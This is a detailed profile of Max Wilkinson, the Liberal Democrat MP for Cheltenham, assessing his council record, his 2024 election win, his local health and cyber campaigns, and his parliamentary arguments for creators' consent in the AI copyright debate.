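# Max Wilkinson: from Cheltenham councillor to Liberal Democrat MP and frontbench spokesperson

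## Journalist, communications consultant and Cheltenham councillor, 2007 to 2024

Max Wilkinson is the Liberal Democrat member of Parliament (MP) for Cheltenham, a spa town in Gloucestershire, England. He has been an MP since 4 July 2024 and is now his party's home affairs spokesperson, according to UK Parliament's *Max Wilkinson*. As its culture, media and sport spokesperson from September 2024 to September 2025, he argued that AI developers should need creators' permission to train on their work.

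Before entering Parliament, Wilkinson spent ten years on Cheltenham Borough Council, nearly four of them in its cabinet. Before and alongside his time on the council, he worked as a newspaper reporter and then in public relations. Most of the achievements his party lists for him date from his council years, and many can be checked against council papers.

### What a councillor, a cabinet member and a spokesperson can decide

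Cheltenham's 40 borough councillors each represent a ward. As the full council, they set the budget and the main policies. The cabinet makes most other decisions. It consists of the leader and a handful of councillors the leader picks, each running one area such as housing. Councillors receive an allowance rather than a salary, so many keep another job.

The division of power matters for everything Wilkinson did before 2020, because full council can often only make requests. In a debate about a petition to keep the town's flower beds, a councillor asked whether full council could take the decision over from the cabinet, and the council's head of law replied that it was an executive matter for the cabinet to decide (Cheltenham Borough Council, 2017). The borough cabinet can decide a fair amount about housing and parks, but very little about roads. At the same meeting, cabinet members had to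 refer questions about cycle lanes and the timing of a road scheme to Gloucestershire County Council, the highways authority.

A frontbench spokesperson for a party outside government has less formal power than a borough cabinet member. The spokesperson sets out the party's position on a subject, questions ministers and proposes changes to bills, but does not run a department or public service.

A bill is a draft law that has to pass both the Commons and the House of Lords. First reading is a formality. At second reading, MPs debate the bill's principles and can reject it. A committee then goes through it clause by clause, the whole House can amend it at report stage, and third reading is the final vote. The other House goes through the same stages, the two Houses settle their differences over amendments, and royal assent turns the bill into an Act. The government controls most of the Commons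 timetable, so few bills from MPs outside the government become law without its support.

According to UK Parliament, Wilkinson voted on 17 November 2026 for a new clause at the report stage of the Immigration and Asylum Bill. MPs rejected the clause by 410 to 60. He then voted against the whole bill at third reading, but it passed by 290 to 94.

### Newspapers and public relations

Wilkinson studied business management and administration at Cardiff University, graduated in 2007 and went into local journalism. His first permanent job was at the Weston Mercury in Somerset, and he later moved to Cheltenham to report for the Gloucestershire Echo. The Cheltenham Liberal Democrats' campaign profile, *Max Wilkinson*, traces his interest in housing and the environment to his time as a reporter in the town.

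In 2012 he left newspapers for a communications job at Cheltenham Ladies' College, a private girls' school. Two years later he joined Camargue, a communications agency. According to Cheltenham Liberal Democrats, his work as a consultant was community relations on large infrastructure and planning projects in both the public and private sectors. Broadly, that means explaining a proposed scheme to the people who will live next to it and dealing with their objections. He did this until 2021, so the job overlapped with his council seat for about seven years and with his first months in the cabinet.

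### Park ward and Oakley ward

He won his first council seat in 2014, in Park ward, beating the leader of the council's Conservative group. In 2018 he moved to Oakley and won with 768 votes (54.2%), against 331 for Labour and 317 for the Conservatives, on a turnout of 33%. Oakley was safer than Park, where the new Liberal Democrat candidate held the seat by just 53 votes that night. He won Oakley again in 2022. During these years he also stood for Parliament in Stroud and then in Cheltenham, losing both times.

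The 2018 elections left the Liberal Democrats with 32 of the 40 seats, so a motion from one of their own councillors was unlikely to fail. That the council adopted something Wilkinson proposed is therefore weak evidence that he was persuasive. The unanimous votes he won are somewhat stronger evidence, but what the cabinet did afterwards is a better test.

### The £180 million for housing

Cheltenham Liberal Democrats say Wilkinson led a successful campaign on affordable homes, "resulting in £180million investment for local families".

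Wilkinson campaigned on housing. In December 2015 he proposed a motion, printed in Cheltenham Borough Council's *Motions* (2015), against a government plan to extend the Right to Buy to tenants of housing associations, which are non-profit landlords. Councils would have had to sell their most valuable houses to pay for it. Wilkinson pointed out that Cheltenham had 2,500 households on its waiting list and few sites for replacement homes. He asked the council to oppose the plan jointly with neighbouring councils and to write to Alex Chalk, the town's Conservative MP, but did not ask it to borrow or build.

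Nearly three years later, in September 2018, Cheltenham Borough Council's cabinet recommended lending up to £100 million to Cheltenham Borough Homes, the council's housing company, plus a £300,000 grant to develop the scheme (*Housing Investment Plan*, 2018). Full council approved the plan that October. Cheltenham Borough Homes expected it to help deliver around 500 new homes for rent. The council and the company later put the sum at £180 million.

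It is unclear whether Wilkinson brought this about. He was not in the cabinet, and the published decision assigns the follow-up to council officers and the cabinet members for housing and finance, without mentioning him. He may well have had influence, since Peter Jeffries, who seconded the 2015 motion, was cabinet member for housing by October 2017, and councillors in a ruling party do much of their arguing in private. But the claim that he led the fight and that the money followed from it relies on his party's account.

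The sum itself is easier to test, and here the local party overstates. The £180 million is the size of a plan, which is how the national party puts it in Liberal Democrats' *Max Wilkinson*. Actual spending has been much lower:

- In Cheltenham Borough Council's *Key priority 3*, the council reported that it had spent £35 million on 136 homes. That is about a fifth of the total, at roughly £257,000 a home. It planned 450 more.
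- In Cheltenham Borough Council's *Delivering aim A*, it counted investing "a further £80m" of the plan as success.
- For the five years from 2024-25 to 2028-29, Cheltenham Borough Council proposed £104.7 million on top of the £35 million already spent. That would bring the total to about £140 million by spring 2029, if everything goes to schedule.

Some of the money may not have been for affordable homes either. When Cheltenham Borough Council discussed its housing budget for 2020-21, the cabinet member for finance described a programme of new council housing and separate resources for Cheltenham Borough Homes to provide homes at market rent. If the £180 million includes the original £100 million loan, which seems likely, part of it was not meant for people who need a subsidised rent.

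The most reliable count of completed homes is the 136 that the first £35 million paid for. Cheltenham Borough Homes aimed for a pipeline of 500 affordable homes by March 2023, but a pipeline can include unbuilt homes. The company reported that at that point its record was 182 new affordable homes in eleven years, which may include some of the 136.

### Two motions in 2019

On 18 February 2019 Wilkinson asked full council to call for a climate emergency declaration. By October 2020 more than 300 British councils and combined authorities had similar ambitions. Wilkinson may not have written all of the motion. It describes a United Nations climate report from October 2018 as "published last month", so somebody probably drafted that passage in November 2018.

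The motion mainly called on the cabinet to pledge to make Cheltenham carbon neutral by 2030, counting both production and consumption emissions. Consumption emissions include those from making goods elsewhere that residents buy, so this was a very ambitious promise for a borough council, which controls neither the roads nor the shops. Wilkinson also wanted the cabinet to press the government for powers and money, and to report back within six months.

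According to the minutes, Cheltenham Borough Council's *Notices of Motion*, one councillor asked what the town's carbon position was. Others thought eleven years was extremely tight, worried about the cost, or wondered whether the council should stick to the services it must provide by law. Wilkinson answered that the council had to be ambitious and that the call for help from Westminster was essential. Councillors then voted unanimously for the motion.

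The cabinet acted on it by declaring a climate emergency on 9 July 2019, according to Cheltenham Borough Council's *The climate emergency declaration*. The council hired a consultant, Simon Graham, to plan a route to carbon neutrality, and its leader wrote to the government asking for funding and the power to set tougher local standards. In February 2020 the council set aside £425,000 to start the work.

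Cheltenham Borough Council's *Carbon Neutral Cheltenham* (2019) names the cabinet members Alex Hegenbarth and Chris Coleman, not Wilkinson, as the leads for this stage. But according to the same source, the cabinet member for corporate services introduced the report to full council as a response to the February motion. The party's claim that Wilkinson introduced the climate declaration is therefore much better supported than the housing claim, because the documents connect his motion to a sum in the budget. Only the party's account supports the further claim that he ran a public forum on what to do next.

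Five weeks after the climate vote, the council unanimously agreed that Cheltenham should become a Town of Sanctuary, a title for places that commit to welcoming refugees. The party says Wilkinson introduced this motion too. Open Council Network's *Decision to award a small grant to Cheltenham Welcomes Refugees* (2024) confirms the vote of 25 March 2019 but does not confirm who proposed the motion.

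The traceable funding was small and came years later, after a second motion in June 2023. The council gave £1,000 to the local group Cheltenham Welcomes Refugees for 2023-24 and £20,200 to a county refugee charity for 2025-26. Open Council Network's *Decision to award a grant to Gloucestershire Action for Refugees* (2025) shows that the second grant came from funding meant to help councils with the costs of supporting asylum seekers. The 2019 vote was mostly a statement of welcome, which had some value, but there is little basis for crediting it with the later grants.

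### In the cabinet, 2020 to 2024

The council leader appointed Wilkinson to the cabinet on 1 September 2020. Cheltenham Borough Council's *Appointment of Cabinet Members* (2020) lists his title as Climate and Communities, though his party calls the job "Cabinet Member for Climate Emergency". Councillors had changed the council's constitution that February to allow for this new post and an economy post, which went to Victoria Atherstone, who had seconded Wilkinson's climate motion.

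He now had to deliver a target he had proposed. Within six months, in *The Cheltenham Zero partnership*, an article for his party's environmental group, Wilkinson (2021) admitted that Covid had delayed the work and that "we had stalled" after publishing the consultant's report. He also distinguished between two goals combined in the slogan of net zero by 2030. He thought the council could still make itself carbon neutral by then, but that the target for the whole borough would be "difficult to achieve" because a district council had so little money and so few powers. Doubters had said much the same in 2019.

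His answer was a partnership called Cheltenham Zero, in which the council would fund a local voluntary organisation, Vision 21, to bring campaigners, businesses and bodies such as the NHS together on joint projects. Wilkinson argued that people take up community-led schemes more readily than orders from "men in offices". More than 120 people attended the opening online conference, and he hoped that dozens of organisations would sign up the following month. This looks like a sensible choice for a council that could not compel anyone to take part, but its weakness is that partners can do as little as they like.

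The council now has an action plan, *Pathway to Net Zero*, and Cheltenham Liberal Democrats say Wilkinson led on it. They still describe it as shaping the town's journey to net zero by 2030, without the caution he expressed in 2021, and do not say how far emissions fell while he was in charge.

The party credits Wilkinson with "tough new rules on planning" in one place and "new green planning guidance" further down the same page. The second description is safer. In English planning law, guidance of this sort explains how a council will apply the policies in its existing local plan. Planners have to take it into account, but it cannot create new requirements, so a developer has more room to argue than the word "rules" suggests. The claim that Wilkinson initiated the guidance also comes from the party.

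The same is true of two other items from this period. The Connecting Cheltenham report set out a strategy for sustainable travel, much of which would have needed the county council's agreement because the county runs the roads. The party also says he "helped to deliver" the town's first carbon neutral council houses, but that phrase could describe almost any contribution.

In May 2022 he moved to a wider post covering economic development, culture, tourism and wellbeing. The evidence is thinnest for this period, and all of it comes from Cheltenham Liberal Democrats. They say he worked on a plan for the high street, secured more money for food banks and launched a concession card that gave food bank users cheaper access to the leisure centre. They also say he sat on the Cheltenham Culture Board and helped save the town's Paint Festival. These claims are plausible, and a borough cabinet member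 can bring about something like the concession card. The post also gave him two years of dealings with arts organisations before he took on his party's culture brief in Parliament. He left the council in May 2024 to concentrate on winning the Cheltenham seat.

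## Winning Cheltenham and taking the culture brief

The general election of 4 July 2024 was Wilkinson's third attempt to enter Parliament. At his first, in Stroud in June 2017, he came third with 2,053 votes (3.2%) and lost his £500 deposit. Stroud was a contest between Labour and the Conservatives, and a Liberal Democrat had little chance of winning.

Cheltenham was a much better prospect. The Liberal Democrats had held the seat until the Conservative Alex Chalk won it in 2015, and later in 2017 they chose Wilkinson to win it back. He lost to Chalk by 981 votes in December 2019, according to UK Parliament's *2019 General Election*, but beat him by 7,210 in 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Cheltenham*.

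| | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson (Liberal Democrat) | 27,505 | 25,076 | −2,429 |
| Chalk (Conservative) | 28,486 | 17,866 | −10,620 |
| Labour | 2,921 | 2,665 | −256 |
| Green | no candidate | 3,160 | +3,160 |
| Others | 445 | 775 | +330 |
| All votes | 59,357 | 49,542 | −9,815 |
| Turnout | 73.2% | 65.1% | −8.1 points |

Wilkinson won with 2,429 fewer votes than he had received in his 2019 defeat, because Chalk's vote fell by more than four times as much. The totals do not show how many of Chalk's former supporters stayed at home and how many switched. Wilkinson probably lost some votes to the Greens, who had not stood in 2019. Reform UK, which took Conservative votes in much of the country, had no candidate in Cheltenham, so a split in the right-wing vote does not explain the result.

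The comparison is approximate because a 2023 review changed the constituency's boundaries. Parliament puts Wilkinson's gain at 4.7 percentage points and Chalk's loss at 12.4. These figures seem to allow for the new boundaries. If they do, Chalk would have led by about 2.6 points in 2019 on the new map, compared with 1.7 on the old one, making the redrawn seat, if anything, slightly harder for Wilkinson to win.

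The Conservatives lost votes almost everywhere that year, which probably accounts for most of his majority. But his share of the vote rose by several points, to 50.6%, while his party's national share rose by less than one point. Some of that difference may be due to him, and some to the party's decision to concentrate on seats it could win.

Chalk was Justice Secretary at the time and the first MP for Cheltenham to sit in the Cabinet. Wilkinson campaigned against him partly on health. He wanted a new GP surgery for the growing town, and he disputed Chalk's claims of success over Cheltenham General Hospital, where the accident and emergency department had operated at night only as a minor injuries unit since 2013.

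### The maiden speech and the birth unit

UK Parliament's *Max Wilkinson Elections won* dates Wilkinson's maiden speech to 23 July 2024. New MPs customarily praise their constituency and predecessor and avoid controversy, and he mostly did so. He thanked Chalk and commended his advice to follow the evidence on prison numbers, but he also called it a disgrace that more than 700 people in so wealthy a town regularly used food banks. Lib Dem Voice's *Maiden speech* gives the text, in which he promised that the priority he would pursue "relentlessly" was to undo the harm to local health services.

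Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust stopped births at the Aveta Birth Centre, a midwife-led unit at Cheltenham General, in April 2022 because it was short of staff, and called the closure temporary. Since then, women in Cheltenham have had to travel to Gloucester or Stroud to give birth in a hospital or birth unit. In his first months as an MP, Wilkinson sought cross-party agreement among Gloucestershire's MPs that the unit should fully reopen. They debated the county's maternity services in October 2024.

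This brought no quick result. In 2025 the trust said it had recruited the equivalent of 25 full-time midwives, but the unit would stay shut for the foreseeable future. The BBC's *Maternity unit to stay shut for foreseeable future* reported that the trust wanted to wait for a local assessment of health needs and a national review of maternity care.

In September 2025 Wilkinson accepted that safety came first, but argued that the trust owed the town a plan that included births, because it had blamed the closure on midwife numbers and now said those had recovered. In *Births at Cheltenham hospital 'must be restored', says MP*, Garcia (2025) also reported the trust's position that births were falling but becoming more complicated, with more caesareans, and that it still needed more obstetricians. Wilkinson had a fair point about the word "temporary", but less of an answer to the shortage of doctors,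 which new midwives could not fix.

That November he complained in Parliament that talks on reopening would not start until the following spring, as Garcia (2025) reported in *Concerns talks on Cheltenham maternity unit won't begin until spring*. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust now plans to reopen the unit on 1 February 2027, according to its *Maternity updates*, nearly five years after the closure.

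Wilkinson repeatedly asked for the reopening, which is now due, but the evidence does not establish that he caused it. The trust's explanation is about staffing. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Community transformation programme* dates the work to June 2025 and lists unequal access, burnout and an on-call system that left midwives tired and home births liable to be cancelled at short notice. The trust's solution is a single countywide team that supports births wherever they happen, instead of separate staffing for each building. The work began after the MPs' debate but before Wilkinson's demand in September 2025, so political pressure may have helped, though the new staffing system looks like the more direct cause.

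### Golden Valley

Wilkinson's other main local subject was cyber security. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has its headquarters in Cheltenham. The borough council is leading Golden Valley, a £1 billion development on neighbouring land, with offices and homes around a National Cyber Innovation Centre. In his maiden speech, Wilkinson asked for reform of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Security researchers have long complained that the Act can criminalise their work. He also became a vice-chair of the all-party parliamentary group on cyber innovation.

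As an MP he lobbied for £20 million of government money for the innovation centre, and the government confirmed the funding in November 2024. He deserves little credit for this, because the Conservative government had provisionally awarded the money a year earlier, when Wilkinson was the council's cabinet member for economic development. Cheltenham Borough Council (2023) quoted him calling the award "unequivocally good news". Chalk credited his own "lobbying behind the scenes", according to the BBC's *Cheltenham's Golden Valley cyber site awarded £20m*. On 7 June, four weeks before Wilkinson became an MP, Cheltenham Borough Council (2024) announced that it had signed a memorandum with the government to secure the money.

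The new Labour government could still have cancelled the £20 million award. On 1 November, Angela Rayner, the Deputy Prime Minister, protected all the projects her ministry managed under the first three rounds of the Levelling Up Fund, the previous government's regeneration scheme (Cheltenham Borough Council, 2024). Cheltenham would therefore very likely have kept its money whoever its MP was. Wilkinson may have a better claim to some credit for the original award, through his council post, but the council leader, the council's officers and Chalk could also claim credit for it.

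The case for his influence is somewhat stronger on the motorway junction that will serve the site. In January 2026 the government agreed to provide another £71.5 million for Junction 10 of the M5, which closed the scheme's funding gap. This decision concerned a single project, so local pressure had more chance to matter. In Gloucestershire County Council's *Additional £71.5m secured to deliver transformative M5 Junction 10 Improvements Scheme*, Wilkinson credited "a lot of campaigning work in Parliament and by the local business community". Cameron Thomas, the MP for neighbouring Tewkesbury, credited campaigners, the county council and MPs. Ministers also had their own reason to pay, since the county council expects the junction to make room for more than 20,000 homes.

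### A frontbench post after eleven weeks

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, appointed Wilkinson culture, media and sport spokesperson on 18 September 2024, eleven weeks after the election. The party had grown from 11 MPs at the 2019 election to 72. The Liberal Democrats' *Ed Davey unveils new Lib Dem frontbench team* (2024) lists 33 people in the Commons team, nearly half of the party's MPs, so a frontbench job for a new MP was less unusual than it would have been a few years earlier.

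He replaced Jamie Stone, a Scottish MP who had held the culture brief since September 2020. Stone had become chair of a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that conducts inquiries and examines the government's work. Chairs cannot be spokespeople, as Layton (2024) explained in *Lib Dems name new Culture Spokesperson in seismic reshuffle*, so Layton's description of Stone as "deposed" is too strong.

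Wilkinson suited the vacant culture, media and sport brief, having covered football as a freelance reporter in addition to his newspaper and council work. Chown (2024) reports in *Cheltenham MP appointed parliament spokesperson for culture, media and sport* that he wrote on LinkedIn, "I'm sure it'll be an ace job."

In the Commons he faced Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, and her ministers, especially Chris Bryant, the arts minister. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) reprints his exchanges with Bryant from Hansard, the official record of debates. The exchanges are good-humoured. Many of Wilkinson's questions end in a pun on a song title, and Bryant, who makes similar jokes, told him he was "worse than me".

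### Touring artists, schools and councils

AI and copyright became the most contested part of the brief. On other issues he often agreed with the government's aims but complained about its pace.

Since Brexit, British musicians and other performers touring the European Union have had to follow each country's own rules on visas and work permits. In January 2025 Wilkinson told MPs that the number of British artists touring there had fallen by 23% between 2017 and 2023, and blamed the Conservatives' Brexit deal for leaving performers out. The pandemic fell within that period, so the deal cannot have caused the whole drop, though it plainly made touring harder. His party wanted free and simple arrangements for short trips.

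When the government announced a new agreement with the EU in May 2025, Wilkinson complained that it contained nothing concrete for performers. Bryant replied that Labour should lobby Europe's socialist governments and the Liberal Democrats its liberal ones. By July, Wilkinson said his party had started those talks, and Bryant said he had spoken to the responsible EU commissioner and four of his European counterparts. Ministers could not settle the matter without the EU, and Wilkinson, as a spokesperson for Britain's third party, had even less power to do so. In January 2026, after Wilkinson had moved to another post, Bryant was still promising a deal.

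Wilkinson also wanted Britain to rejoin Creative Europe, the EU's fund for film and the arts. He put this to Nandy in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *32 Max Wilkinson debates*, and she replied that she could not comment while negotiations with the EU continued.

On education, he said that more than 40% of schools no longer entered pupils for GCSE music or drama, the exams taken at 16, and that almost 90% did not offer dance. The Liberal Democrats would put arts subjects back into the core curriculum. Councils had historically been the largest funders of culture in their areas, and he feared that social care and children's services would squeeze out the arts as the government reorganised local government. He knew the problem first-hand and gave the Cheltenham Literature Festival as an example. The festival sold plenty of tickets and reached about 23,000 children a year, he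 said, but cuts in funding and help in kind had forced its organisers to make hard choices.

In April 2025, after fans had paid hundreds of pounds extra to see Oasis, Wilkinson called for a ban on reselling concert tickets above face value. Bryant pointed out that the government was already consulting on a limit on resale prices, with options from face value to 30% above it.

### Sport, newspapers and political coverage

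Wilkinson treated sport largely as a health policy. In a debate on the Paris Olympics and Paralympics in October 2024, he said that physical inactivity was associated with one in six deaths in Britain, and he proposed that pitches, pools and courts should count as "critical health infrastructure". He blamed the state of many facilities on years of cuts to councils, but did not explain in that speech what the label would require or who would pay. He also wanted more international cricket, rugby, golf and tennis on free-to-air television, and perhaps some live Premier League football.

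The Liberal Democrats supported the Football Governance Bill, which set up an independent regulator for the men's professional game in England, and tried to widen it. In committee in June 2025, Wilkinson moved an amendment to make care for former players with neurodegenerative conditions linked to their careers central to the regulator's approach, according to Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens*. In July he argued for new clauses that would require a "golden share" for supporters' groups, as Beyond the Vote records. This special share would let them veto some changes that a club's owner wanted.

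Some of his written questions followed local interests. Cheltenham is a racing town, and he asked whether ministers would step in to raise the levy that bookmakers pay to horse racing to 11.5% and extend it to bets on overseas races. The government preferred the two industries to reach a voluntary deal. In July 2025, when the government planned to let foreign states own up to 15% of a British newspaper, Wilkinson asked whether a company wholly owned by the Chinese government could buy such a stake. The minister, Stephanie Peacock, did not rule it out, replying that the government would apply the rules case by case, according to Parallel Parliament.

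On 6 May 2025 Wilkinson told the Commons that a Reform UK social media account had altered a clip of him in the chamber so that he seemed to call Nigel Farage, the party's leader, a four-letter expletive. The Deputy Speaker replied that nobody should manipulate clips of proceedings in a misleading way, and advised him to raise the matter with Parliament's director of audio and video (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

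He also campaigned to extend the rules on equal coverage of political parties. British broadcasters must already treat politics with due impartiality and give parties appropriate weight at elections, but they do not have to give them equal airtime. His party stood to gain from a stricter rule, since it had 72 MPs and often complained that Reform UK, with far fewer, got more attention. The campaign was unfinished when he moved to home affairs in September 2025, and according to Lib Dem Voice's *What does Ed Davey's reshuffle tell us?*, it was left to his successor, Anna Sabine, to continue.

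## Arguing for creators' consent in the AI and copyright debates

In December 2024, three months after Wilkinson took the culture brief, the government began consulting on whether AI developers should need permission to train their models on copyright works. Developers train generative AI on billions of pieces of text, music and images, many of them copied from the internet. In the UK, this copying requires a licence from the copyright owner unless a legal exception applies. Developers and owners disagree about what the existing exceptions allow, and the leading developers train their models in countries with clearer or looser rules.

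The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out four options:

- Leave the law as it is.
- Require a licence in every case. This is opt-in: developers can train on a work only if its owner has agreed.
- Let developers train on copyright works without permission, with few or no restrictions.
- Let developers train on a work unless its owner has reserved the right, and make them more open about what they use. This is opt-out.

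The government preferred opt-out, which resembles a rule the EU adopted in 2019. It thought opt-in would make Britain a less attractive place to develop AI. It also said it would not introduce opt-out without transparency measures and an easy way for copyright owners to refuse.

### What the choice means for a composer

Under opt-in, a composer with songs on her own website, on a streaming service and in videos posted by other people does not have to do anything to withhold them. A developer who wants the songs has to get a licence from her, or from her publisher if it controls the rights, and cannot treat her silence as consent.

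Under an opt-out system, developers could use her songs for AI training unless she attached a notice refusing permission that software can read. The most widely used tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should avoid. She can put one on her own site but not on the streaming service's. The government admitted that robots.txt works on whole sites rather than individual songs, and that it does not let owners accept search engines while refusing AI training. It also admitted that marking one copy of a song would leave the unmarked copies open to use. It suggested making developers avoid every copy of a reserved work, but was still asking the public how that might work.

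So in theory opt-in is much better for her, but she might gain less in practice. Opt-in alone would not show her whether a developer had used her songs, and a developer could leave them out or train on them abroad. Wilkinson had a clear answer on disclosure but took longer to find one on training abroad.

### The techno-optimist and the chatbot

On 27 January 2025, in a general debate on the creative industries, Wilkinson called himself "a techno-optimist" and said it would be daft for the MP for a town full of cyber-security firms to make Luddite arguments. He welcomed AI in the health service and in dealings with councils. But he argued that the arts were different, because people would have less reason to create if they did not get paid by default. He cited Robin, a Cheltenham composer, who had stopped recommending creative work to young people as a living because it would not pay.

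Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025) gives the full speech, in which Wilkinson backed opt-in by quoting the chatbot Google Gemini. He called it an "expert" and named it only after quoting it. Its answers listed three benefits of opt-in, which were that it gave creators control, could bring them payment through licences and helped original work keep its value. They also listed two drawbacks, more administration for creators and less training data for AI. Wilkinson remarked that the second did not seem much of a drawback for creators. When he asked what would happen if creators lost their rights, the answer included lost income and "domination by AI operators".

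This was a good debating trick but weak evidence. A chatbot builds its answers from patterns in text that people have written, sometimes with the help of a web search, so Gemini's reply shows that these arguments for opt-in are common, but not that they are correct. A request for the advantages of opt-out would probably have produced an equally tidy list. Wilkinson partly acknowledged this when he said that Gemini was drawing on human discussion from across the internet. But he also said it seemed "aware of its own power", which nothing in the answer supports, and two weeks later he told MPs that AI models "admit" the risk to creativity. Chris Bryant, the minister, was no more careful, telling the same February debate that he had asked ChatGPT for the Conservative shadow Secretary of State's views on copyright and that it had found none.

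In January, Bryant made the more serious point that companies could train overseas and use British work without paying for it if Britain tightened copyright in the way several MPs wanted. The law of the country where a copy is made normally governs that copy, so a British opt-in rule would not by itself apply to a developer copying British songs in California.

Wilkinson later accepted that opt-in might put Britain out of step with other countries, but asked whether giving the creative industries "more respect" was such a terrible idea. That is a reasonable priority, but it does not answer Bryant's point, since a composer gains little from a law that developers can avoid by moving a data centre.

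He could have found a better reply in the government's own consultation. Its licensing option would have applied to any firm providing services in the UK, wherever it trained its models. The government objected that such a rule would be hard to enforce and might leave Britain without some of the most capable models. Wilkinson could also have pointed out that the opt-out option had a similar weakness, because a firm that could already train freely elsewhere had little reason to come to Britain, where owners could refuse. Some people in the AI sector later made roughly this complaint, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

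If ministers insisted on opt-out, Wilkinson still wanted creators to be automatically identified and paid when a developer crawled and reproduced their work. Automatic payment amounts to a compulsory licence, which lets developers use work without permission as long as they pay. India's government proposed such a scheme in December 2025, with a public agency collecting the money and distributing it through bodies that represent rights holders. Attribution would be much harder, because a model learns statistical patterns from an enormous number of works and a song it generates may have no single identifiable source. Wilkinson did not say who would set the price or how to divide the money.

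### Second reading of the Data Bill

The Data Bill originally had no provisions on AI and copyright. At report stage in the House of Lords, peers voted to add clauses from Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits independently of the parties. Fortune (2025) described her as taking a leading role in the creative industries' campaign. The News Media Association's *Response to the Data (Use and Access) Bill Committee's Call for Evidence* argued that the clauses would make existing copyright law enforceable against AI developers.

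The bill reached its Commons second reading on 12 February 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* records that Wilkinson backed the Lords amendments and said his party wanted an opt-in system. In the debate, he also raised Jools' law, his proposal on bereaved parents' access to their children's accounts.

His main new argument was that "all data is not equal". He said AI could use health data to help doctors with diagnosis, or handle people's exchanges with the council about bins, and he did not want to hold back firms working in science and medicine. But he argued that literature, music and art were "creative endeavour" and needed different treatment. The distinction is partly useful, because a patient's scan mainly raises questions of privacy, while a poem mainly raises questions of copyright. But copyright also protects academic papers and computer software, so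 an opt-in rule would affect a company training a medical model on journal articles. The existing legal exception for non-commercial research would not help that company, and Wilkinson did not say whether it should have to buy licences.

He then argued that protecting copyright would produce better AI. Human writing might become a minority of the text online, he said, and a model trained on bad data would give bad results. Licensing would give developers high-quality human work, and the public would trust models more if their training data were traceable.

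The point about tracing is sound, because a developer that buys licences has to know what it is buying. The claim about quality is weaker, since a model learns the same things from a novel whether or not the developer paid for it. A licensing rule could even leave developers with fewer good works if many owners refused or charged too much. Wilkinson's case is stronger over a longer period, because if unpaid authors and musicians give up, later models will have less new human work to learn from. No one knows how large that effect would be.

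Wilkinson overstated the threat when he said that one of the consultation's options would "abolish the copyright protections" on which creative livelihoods depend. Even the broadest option would have removed only owners' control over data mining, which includes AI training. Under the government's preferred option, owners could still have refused to allow it.

He also pressed the Conservatives for a position and offered to give way if their spokesman, shadow minister Ben Spencer, wanted to state one, but Spencer stayed in his seat. When Wilkinson later asked him whether he supported opt-in, Spencer replied that it would be wrong to make a unilateral declaration during a live consultation. Wilkinson's challenge was fair, though the Conservatives had some reason for caution, as the consultation had 13 days left to run.

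### "Opt in or opt out"

Wilkinson spoke again on 23 April, after the government had used the Commons committee stage to remove Kidron's clauses. James Frith, a Labour MP, had secured the debate. It took place in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, where MPs cannot vote on the subject they are debating.

Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* records Wilkinson's most specific proposals. He wanted existing copyright law to bind web crawlers and AI models, developers to disclose how and where they used people's work, and creators to have a clear way to give consent and receive payment. He also began to answer Bryant's January objection by arguing that Britain should work through the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, and that creators needed protections that would "travel with their work" across borders.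 An international agreement would solve the problem, but it was unlikely to come soon because the United States, the EU and Japan already had looser rules or arguments over them.

Wilkinson dismissed technology companies' claim that opt-in would be too complex, replying, "Well, they would, wouldn't they?" The companies' interest is a good reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false. A developer that needs billions of items cannot negotiate separately with every owner. Collective licences, which let one body license the work of many members at once, would reduce the difficulty, and Wilkinson might have done better to mention them.

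The speech is also inconsistent. Wilkinson said that consent "should be the default", which means opt-in, but then said that creators should have the right to "opt in or opt out" of AI training. The dispute was about what happens when a creator does neither, and a general right to say yes or no is compatible with the government's plan as well as his own, so a minister could have quoted the phrase back at him. Wilkinson probably just meant that the choice should belong to the creator, since he criticised the "suggested opt-out system" in the same speech and had endorsed opt-in in February.

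### The Collins and Kidron amendments

At the bill's Commons report stage on 7 May, Wilkinson told MPs about a roundtable he had held with creative people in Cheltenham, and supported amendments led by Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat science and technology spokesperson. He had already mentioned the roundtable in April, when he said the participants were extremely worried about what they assumed the government was proposing. He said local technology start-ups also feared that AI companies would scrape their innovations. A few conversations in one town cannot show how common that fear is, but they suggest that not every technology firm stood to gain from looser copyright.

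Westminster Brief prints the clauses. New clause 2, which Collins moved, would have required ministers to make AI models and crawlers with links to the UK comply with British copyright law, wherever the training took place. This was the answer to Bryant that Wilkinson had lacked in January, although it did not remove the government's worry about enforcement. The clauses grouped with it would have required developers to:

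- name their crawlers and use separate ones for search and for AI training;
- publish the sources of their training data, with monthly updates;
- face penalties from the data regulator and claims for damages from copyright owners.

Decision Marketing's *Data reforms inch closer but Govt fails to defuse AI row* describes Collins as reintroducing the change that Kidron had won in the Lords. The technology department was responsible for the Data Bill, so Collins, who shadowed that department, led for the party. Wilkinson told the PPA, the magazine publishers' trade body, that he and Collins had worked "as a tag-team" (*Max Wilkinson MP on journalism, that deep fake*). That fairly describes their speeches, but Kidron led the campaign in Parliament and Collins took it into the Commons, while Wilkinson argued and voted for it.

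MPs rejected new clause 2. Kidron and her allies in the Lords then sent the Commons a series of weaker proposals, and the government defeated each one.

| Date in 2025 | Proposal | MPs for | MPs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | New clause 2: British copyright law applies wherever training takes place | 88 | 287 |
| 14 May | Lords amendment 49B: developers must disclose their use of copyright works | 168 | 297 |
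| 22 May | Lords amendment 49D: a revised disclosure duty | 124 | 195 |
| 3 June | Lords amendment 49F: ministers must make a statement and bring forward a draft bill | 185 | 317 |
| 10 June | Keep 49F rather than accept extra government reports | 189 | 303 |

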